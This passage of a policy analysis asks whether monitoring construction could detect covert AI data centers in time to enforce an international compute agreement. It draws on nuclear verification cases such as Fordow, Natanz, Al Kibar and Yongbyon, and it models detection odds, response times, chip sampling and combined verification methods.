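Early reporting also gives inspectors something to check during construction. After Iran went back to the 180-day rule in 2007, it told the IAEA that a visit to its unfinished reactor at Arak was no longer justified. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) rejected this. Code 3.1 sets when a state must hand over a design, but the inspection agreement itself lets the IAEA verify that design at any stage of construction.

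### The dispute over Fordow

Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003, shortly after its secret enrichment plant at Natanz was exposed. In March 2007, after new United Nations sanctions, Iran announced that it would suspend the rule, as World Nuclear News reported in *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. The IAEA replied that a state cannot suspend such a rule on its own.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, Fordow, which it was building inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later the American, British and French leaders denounced it publicly.

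Whether Iran had reported the plant in time depended on which rule applied. Iran planned to start operating the plant in 2011, so the 180-day rule would have let it wait until at least July 2010, more than nine months after it actually reported. Under the modified rule, the report was about two years late, even accepting Iran's claim that it decided to build the plant only in the second half of 2007.

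The IAEA held that the modified rule still applied. But its legal adviser had said in March 2009, before the disclosure, that returning to the old version was hard to call a breach of the inspection agreement itself. The IAEA had accepted the old version for 22 years, and many states were not yet bound by the new one. Outside lawyers disagreed even about whether the supplement was binding. In an exchange summarised in Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010), James Acton considered such supplements binding contracts, while Dan Joyner argued that they may have no legal force. In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified rule (United Nations, 2011), but Iran did not comply.

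The two sides also disagreed about when the project began. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) cites a claim by Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, that construction started in 2008. Iran then told the IAEA that it started in the second half of 2007. Satellite images showed building work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments said the design work dated from 2006. If the governments were right, Iran had started the plant while it still accepted the modified rule, and its main legal defence failed.

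Iran said the site was one of several protected centres it had prepared for various organisations, and that its nuclear agency received it only later. Images alone could not settle this, because an old photograph can show when digging started but not when somebody decided to put centrifuges in the tunnels. American officials said they had watched the site for years and had held back partly because a building at that stage could have had several uses.

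IAEA inspectors reached Fordow five weeks after Iran disclosed the enrichment plant in a letter. They found room for about 3,000 centrifuges, none of them installed, and a separate building with transformers and water chillers. Iran completed the plant anyway and began enriching uranium there in December 2011.

### Natanz, Al Kibar and Yongbyon

Iran began building the enrichment complex at Natanz in 2001. An exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002, and inspectors first visited the following February. A small pilot plant started that June. Iran then suspended enrichment for much of the next two and a half years while it negotiated with European governments, but the main underground plant began operating in February 2007. Early discovery gave diplomats more than four years to act before the main plant opened. They gained inspections and a pause in enrichment but did not stop the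 plant from opening.

Syria hid its reactor at Al Kibar better. In April 2008, American intelligence officials told reporters that construction had begun in 2001. In 2005 they had indications of a joint Syrian and North Korean project in the region. They searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates, but could not tell what it was for. Syria had covered the reactor building with extra walls and a false roof, and it drew cooling water from the river through buried pipes, so there was no cooling tower to reveal the site's purpose.

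Photographs taken inside the building confirmed in the spring of 2007 that it was a reactor, by then only months from being able to run. Israel bombed it on 6 September. Syria cleared away the ruins and denied that it had been a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was.

North Korea put an enrichment hall inside an existing building, a fuel factory at its Yongbyon nuclear complex that foreign analysts had known about for decades. By its own account, it began converting part of the factory in April 2009, the month it expelled inspectors from the complex. On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials showed the hall to a visiting group of American scientists and said it held 2,000 working centrifuges.

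The American visitors knew that North Korea was interested in enrichment and had announced progress, but they did not expect a finished plant. One of them, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubted that North Korea could have done everything in 19 months. He thought it had probably made and tested equipment at another site first.

### Detection lag and build time

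The table counts a site as detected when outsiders confidently identified it or when somebody revealed it publicly. For Fordow, it uses the 2006 start that the satellite images suggest.

| Site | Work began | Detected | Operation | Detection lag | Build time | Share of build gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | first half of 1981 | July 1983 | 1987 (expected) | 2–2½ years | about 6 years | 33–38% |
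| Natanz, main plant | 2001 | Aug 2002 | Feb 2007 | 8–20 months | 5–6 years | 13–27% |
| Natanz, pilot plant | 2001 | Aug 2002 | June 2003 | 8–20 months | 1½–2½ years | 44–66% |
| Fordow | 2006 | Sept 2009 | Dec 2011 | about 3 years | 5–6 years | 55–63% |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | spring 2007 | autumn 2007 (nearly ready) | 5–6 years | about 6 years | about 93% |
| Yongbyon | April 2009 | Nov 2010 | Nov 2010 | 19 months | 19 months | 100% |

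The four data centers examined earlier became recognisable by their cooling equipment about four fifths of the way through construction. Krasnoyarsk, Natanz and Fordow were found before that point in their own construction, and Al Kibar and Yongbyon after it.

The bigger difference is how long construction takes. If outsiders recognise a site four fifths of the way through a six-year project, they have about 14 months before it is finished. For a 16-month data center project, they would have about three.

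Of these sites, only Krasnoyarsk was discovered mainly through satellite images. An exile group exposed Natanz, and photographs taken inside Al Kibar identified it. Foreign governments gave the IAEA details of Fordow's design that overhead images can't have shown, because the site is inside a mountain. Images were still valuable for confirming and dating these sites once somebody knew where to look.

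### The sites nobody found

The table contains only sites that somebody eventually discovered, so it makes detection look better than it is. Outsiders learned of four of the five projects before the sites were ready to operate. If nobody has found another five, the success rate would be four in ten instead of four in five. Nobody can calculate the true rate without a complete list of secret sites.

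The closest substitute is a country that later had to open its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, as Iraq did after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, and the first machines had started in 1990. The United States bombed the site during the war without knowing what it was, and learned its purpose only afterwards, from a defector and IAEA inspections. The buildings had been visible all along, but analysts were not looking for an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War.

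Smaller sites were easier to miss. Iran tested centrifuges in the Tehran workshop of a company called Kalaye Electric before using Natanz. It fed uranium into some of them in 1999 and 2002, but inspectors learned of this only in 2003, after the existence of Natanz had become public.

The detection dates may also be later than the actual detections, because intelligence agencies often keep what they know secret. The Americans were watching Fordow well before September 2009. A government that stays silent to protect its sources may detect a site quickly and still leave little time for a public response.

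### What carries over to data centers

The reporting duty carries over best. An AI agreement could copy modified Code 3.1 and require a party to declare a data center when it decides to build one. Even the old 180-day deadline would be more useful for data centers than it was for nuclear plants, because data centers take less time to build. For a seven-month project, the deadline would fall about one month after groundbreaking. But the modified rule would apply before anyone clears the land, and a party could not excuse a missing declaration by saying it planned to make one later.

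Krasnoyarsk also shows the value of rules about things that outsiders can see. The United States could point to the radar's location and orientation without knowing what its operators intended. The exemption for space tracking weakened that advantage. An AI agreement that exempted weather centres or ordinary cloud computing could lead to the same kind of dispute, with much less physical evidence to settle it.

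The most important difference is that data centers are common civilian buildings. In January 1984 American analysts knew of five new-generation Soviet radars and one site with only a receiver, so a sixth complete radar was remarkable regardless of its location. There are at least several hundred data centers above 10 MW, and far more warehouses and factories that resemble them during construction. The direction and tilt of a radar's antenna also help show what it is for, because the antenna has to face the area it covers. A data center's orientation and exterior don't show what its chips are computing.

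Nuclear work also leaves traces. Inspectors found uranium particles at Al Kibar even after Syria had demolished the reactor and put up a new building. If a violator removes the chips from a data center, inspectors will find the hall and its power supply but no comparable trace of AI training.

Arms control monitors also had more time after construction ended. A large radar could not defend a country without interceptors and other radars, which would have taken more years to deploy. An enrichment plant has to run for a long time before it produces much. In about its first two and a half years, Natanz made 1,763 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which would have needed much more enrichment for use in a weapon. By contrast, the first building at Abilene could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days.

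The hall at Yongbyon is therefore probably the closest match to a covert data center. North Korea fitted it into an existing building in about the time it takes to build a large data center, and outsiders confirmed what was inside only when North Korea let them in.

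## Would discovery during construction leave time to act?

If a covert data center takes 18 months to build, monitors who rely on satellite images could stop it in time only by settling the dispute within about three months, or by getting work halted while the dispute continues. If the violator refits an existing building in six months, satellite images will almost always give too little warning.

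### A time budget

The table compares rough figures for warning time and response time. It assumes that a third of the construction time remains when cooling equipment makes the site recognisable, which is the more generous end of the earlier estimate. It then allows a month for the next clear image to be taken and for an analyst to notice what it shows, a month to confirm the suspicion, either one month or six for the dispute, and a month to stop the work.

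| Months | 18-month build, quick dispute | 18-month build, slow dispute | 6-month refit, quick dispute | 6-month refit, slow dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cooling equipment is visible | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Until an analyst recognises the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning time | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Confirmation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dispute and inspection | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Stopping the work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
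| Time to spare | 2 | −3 | −2 | −7 |

The quick dispute roughly follows the deadlines Scher and colleagues propose. A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the agreement's governing council then ordered an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council took a week to decide and the inspectors needed three days, the process would take a little over two weeks.

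Six months is not especially slow for arms control, since the United States needed more than four years to get work on the Krasnoyarsk radar stopped. Even a fast inspection may not stop construction. Inspectors reached Fordow five weeks after Iran disclosed the plant, but Iran still finished it.

The best case leaves two months to spare only because of its generous starting assumption. If only a fifth of the construction time remains when the site becomes recognisable, even the quick response finishes about 12 days too late. A tip from an informant would help far more than a faster response. If someone reported the site at the end of month 3, monitors would have 15 months of warning, and even the slow dispute would leave seven months to spare. A tip one month into the refit would leave two months to spare after a quick dispute, but a slow dispute would still end too late.

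A response that comes after construction ends might still interrupt the training. In the quick refit case, the response halts work two months after the cluster is ready. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have finished a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP a month before that, but a cluster of 32,000 would still need about another month.

### The chance of finding the site in time

The budget assumes that monitors recognise the site as soon as they have a clear image of its cooling equipment. They might miss it for months, or never find it. The simplest way to include this is to assume the same chance of detection, p, in every month:

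chance of detection within n months = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If monitors have a 5% chance each month of finding a covert site or training run, they would find 60% of sites during an 18-month build, but only 10% of training runs that last two months. The 60% includes sites found as late as the last week of construction. If the response takes six months, monitors have to find the site in the first 12 months for the response to finish before construction does, and they have a 46% chance of doing so. A two-month run would end before a six-month response could stop it, even if monitors found it on the first day.

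The monthly chance of finding the site also changes during construction. Suppose it is 2% before the cooling equipment is installed, since an informant or a purchase record might reveal the site, and 20% afterward. The table shows the chance of finding the site early enough to stop the project before the cluster can run.

| Response time | Build, 5% throughout | Build, 2% then 20% | Refit, 5% throughout | Refit, 2% then 20% |
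|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 79% | 26% | 41% |
| 1 month | 58% | 74% | 23% | 26% |
| 3 months | 54% | 60% | 14% | 6% |
| 6 months | 46% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

Under the more realistic pattern, in which detection is easier late in the build, monitors find more sites overall but find most of them late. With a six-month response, they would detect 79% of new builds before completion but only 22% in time to stop them. Cutting the response to three months would raise the 22% to 60%. Using better satellites to double the 20% monthly chance of detection late in the build would leave the 22% unchanged, because with a six-month response every detection at that stage comes too late. An agreement may therefore gain more from faster procedures than from more frequent images, unless the images help monitors recognise sites earlier.

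The formula is probably too optimistic because it treats each month's chance of detection as independent, when a disguise that works one month will probably work the next. Suppose half of the covert sites each have a 10% chance of being found each month, and the other half have no chance. The average chance in the first month is still 5%, but over 18 months monitors would find only 42% of the sites instead of the 60% the formula predicts.

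Detection can also continue after the site opens. With a 5% chance of detection each month, adding a three-month training run to the 18-month build raises the total chance from 60% to 66%. If the site operates for three years, the chance rises to 94%. Late discoveries can still lead to sanctions or stop further training, but they can't recover copies of a finished model.

### An unfinished building is not a banned training run

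Early discovery is less useful if the builder hasn't broken any rule yet. A data center without chips hasn't run any computations, and its owner can say that it is for ordinary cloud computing.

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. A site can't break this limit until its chips arrive, usually near the end of construction. If they arrived three months before the cluster could run, as at Abilene, an 18-month project would break the limit around month 15. By then, on the schedule above, monitors would already have been disputing the site for a month. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but this doesn't help while the building is empty.

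Other parts of the draft could apply earlier. A country can raise a concern about any ambiguous situation, which starts the 36-hour and five-day deadlines. The draft forbids deliberate concealment from other countries' satellites, so a false roof could be a violation even if the hall beneath it is empty. It also protects informants who report planned violations and mentions undeclared data centers.

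As a last resort, a country could use sabotage or military force if it had credible evidence that another "imminently intends" to break the rules. An empty data hall is weak evidence of what its builder intends to do. The Soviet Union and Iran each disputed for years what a half-built site was for.

Inspections have a similar problem. Under the draft, a challenge inspection requires credible information about "dangerous AI activities". This term includes preparatory steps, but only those the agreement lists, and constructing a building isn't one of them.

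The council must also approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As written, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues want both countries to keep verifying compliance through their own intelligence services. Neither country can veto the other's intelligence work, but the services have no right to enter the building.

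### Rules that would cover construction

An agreement could make undeclared construction a violation in itself. It could require countries to declare a data center when they decide to build it, as modified Code 3.1 does for nuclear plants. A planned data center has no chips to count yet, so the requirement needs another physical measure, such as whether the building is designed to supply computers with at least 10 megawatts. It should also cover decisions to refit existing buildings, because a violator would otherwise refit one to avoid declaring it.

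With a duty to declare planned data centers in place, a monitor who finds an undeclared hall needs to show only what the hall can support. Electrical drawings, the size of the substation and the number of chillers could be enough to show this, without any evidence about the owner's plans. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals has no category for such a duty. Seven of the proposals include a register of where chips are, and six include challenge inspections.

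Once a country has declared a project, inspectors could carry out the design checks that Baker and colleagues suggest. They might find hidden rooms, or notice that a hall declared at 20 MW has cooling for 100 MW. These checks cannot find undeclared sites, and Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

The agreement would need to let inspectors examine unfinished buildings at undeclared sites, without allowing the suspected country to veto the inspection. It should also specify what happens if that country refuses. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an agreement can define refusal as a procedural violation.

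The draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site before an inspection, which helps catch anyone removing chips. At a construction site, they should also search arriving vehicles, because the chips may not have been delivered yet.

Halting construction during disputes would save monitors the most time. If work stopped as soon as a country filed a formal challenge, they would lose no time to the dispute, but they would still need a month to confirm the suspicion and a month to get the work stopped. In the slow dispute over an 18-month build, they would then stop the work with three months to spare instead of three months too late. The refit gives only one month of warning, so it would still be finished a month before they could stop it.

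Baker and colleagues propose something similar for computers already running. In extreme cases, the monitor could demand that a country turn off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation. Halting construction would usually cost less, because the site isn't earning anything yet, but it is harder to verify. Late in construction most of the work is indoors, so electricians could keep working after the cranes stopped. Inspectors would have to stay at the gate or seal the electrical rooms. If the builder ignored the halt, the other side would at least have a clear violation to respond to.

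| Rule | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a data center at the decision to build | No, only chip clusters and the facilities that hold them | No, only ownership and use of large clusters |
| Check the design during construction | No | Yes, as a supplement |
| Inspect suspicious sites | Yes, within 24 hours of council approval | Yes, as a supplement |
| Halt construction during a dispute | No | No, but pauses for running clusters |

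Countries also have to be willing to use their right to inspect. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has carried out a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, or countries may have considered a challenge too hostile or too likely to fail. An AI agreement could make inspections less confrontational by making some routine or choosing some sites at random.

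### What the rules would cost

In the earlier example of 500 new buildings, a 1% false-positive rate produced about five false alarms alongside the five covert sites, so monitors would need ten inspections to check them all. That fits within the limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year that Scher and colleagues propose. A 5% false-positive rate would produce about 25 false alarms, and monitors would have to leave some suspicious buildings unchecked. A violator could cause more false alarms by building decoys, such as cheap halls with a few chillers outside.

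Acting earlier would probably raise the false-positive rate, because a data center is harder to tell apart from a warehouse before its cooling equipment is installed. To keep inspections for the hardest cases, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification and then investigating the suspicious facility more closely. The owner of a refrigerated warehouse could send plans and customer contracts, and inspectors would need to visit only if these looked suspicious.

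Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise a large data center immediately from the inside, because of its racks and cooling equipment. That is true of a finished data center, but an inspector who arrives when there is only a floor and a roof might have to come back three months later to identify it.

False alarms would be expensive if they stopped work on lawful data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that delaying a 100 MW data center by one year costs $550 million, or about $46 million a month. Wrongly halting five such projects for three months each would cost nearly $700 million, compared with about $105 million if inspectors cleared them in two weeks. Many false alarms would involve cheaper buildings, and the agreement could compensate their owners. But a country could file weak challenges to delay a competitor, so a halt should require some evidence and end automatically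 if the challenger doesn't follow up.

Declaring a data center also reveals where it is and roughly how powerful it will be. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than information about what the chips compute, which could include the model's weights and the developer's methods. They acknowledge that an adversary could use the locations to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips at known sites, because these are easier to strike in a crisis, though a government that fears an attack is unlikely to see that as an advantage.

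A company would probably reveal less by showing inspectors an empty hall than a working data center, because the building doesn't contain any models or user data yet. Military sites are more difficult, since the layout itself may be secret. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on technical monitoring. But instruments have nothing to measure before the equipment arrives, so inspectors would still need to see enough of the building to estimate its power and cooling capacity.

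### Comparison with chip tracking and on-site monitoring

Monitors can also follow chips from the factory, or watch how declared data centers use them. Each method covers a different kind of violation.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Construction monitoring | Large new undeclared sites, including those for old hidden chips | Small sites, most refits, sites finished earlier, misuse of declared sites |
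| Chip tracking | Diversion of known chips, whatever building they go to | Chips hidden before the first count, chips from secret factories |
| Monitoring inside declared sites | Banned training runs on declared chips | Every undeclared site |

On-site monitoring can meet the timing condition even for short training runs, because the response can be almost immediate. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that all the chips in a monitored facility are in one place, so someone can cut their power from a single point. If inspectors notice a banned run after three days and can switch it off the same afternoon, a 29-day run leaves enough time to stop it. But inspectors need continued access to the building and control of the switch, and they lose both if the country expels them.

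Chip tracking can reveal a diversion before the chips are installed. Scher and colleagues would require countries to update their chip registers every 90 days and treat broken chips as working until inspectors confirm their destruction. Updates that far apart would be too slow on their own, since a violator could move chips just after one update and finish a short training run before the next. Regular checks between updates would help detect diversions sooner.

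Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips, and the samples don't have to be large. Suppose a country has declared two million H100s and secretly moves 32,000 of them, enough for a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors check chips at random, they need to look for only about 190 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − (1 − 32,000/2,000,000)¹⁹⁰ ≈ 95%

For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the violator needs only 320 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 19,000 to have the same chance of detecting it. Chip inspection still works in this case, though it takes a hundred times as much effort. But a building with 320 chips may have no external features that an analyst could recognise.

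This difference is central to Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that controlling the chip supply is more robust than searching for hidden sites. However few chips a violator needs, each one must come from a factory, where monitors can start tracking it. If tracking fails, an agreement can still halt chip production because the supply chain is so narrow. Searching has no such fallback once the sites look like ordinary buildings.

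Koopmanschap and Barten say that controls on chip production would eventually weaken too, because simpler factories might be able to make good enough chips in secret. But they expect those factories to remain larger and easier to find than the data centers a violator would need at the same threshold, so the search for hidden data centers would fail first.

The comparison covers only technical feasibility. It assumes that countries do the tracking properly, and leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's work. It also omits consumer graphics cards, which a violator might use if the necessary cluster became small enough. Inspectors need access to Chinese factories and data centers to track Chinese chips, but they can photograph a construction site without China's permission. Construction monitoring can therefore provide some evidence even when a government obstructs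 the other methods.

Detecting construction can also reveal chips that were missing from the first declaration if their owner needs a new building for them. The random checks above would never find those chips because nobody had listed them.

### Combining the methods

A violator will usually choose the method of cheating that monitors are least likely to detect, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system mainly by its weakest point.

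Suppose the response takes three months and detection becomes easier once cooling equipment appears. Under the model above, construction monitoring would then find 60% of new builds in time, but only 6% of refits. The table's other figures are illustrative. They assume that chip tracking and on-site monitoring each catch 90% of the violations they cover early enough to respond, and that informants, interviews and intelligence work expose 30% of violations of any kind early enough.

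| How the violator cheats | Methods that apply | Chance of timely detection | With informants and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site, newly diverted chips | Construction 60%, chips 90% | 96% | 97% |
| New site, old hidden chips | Construction 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Existing building, old hidden chips | Construction 6% | 6% | 34% |
| Banned run at a declared site | On-site monitoring 90% | 90% | 93% |

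A violator with old hidden chips would put them in an existing building, and better monitoring of new construction would not change that choice. Even if monitors found 90% of new sites in time instead of 60%, the lowest chance in the table would still be 34%. Informants and intelligence work raise that chance from 6% to 34% because they can expose any kind of violation.

Searching existing buildings would help too. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every site with unusually high power use, including all aluminium smelters, to check for secret conversions into data centers. If repeated visits independently caught 30% of refits in time, the combined chance of catching a refit in time would rise from 34% to 54%. Construction monitoring supports this search because a violator who avoids new buildings has to find an old one with enough power. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, there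 are far fewer such buildings than empty sites to build on.

Koopmanschap and Barten also favour combining methods, as long as the methods are independent. The percentages in the table are calculated as if they were, which is too optimistic for a determined state. A government strict enough to keep its builders and engineers quiet would probably also hide the deliveries and disguise the cooling equipment, so several methods could fail at the same site.
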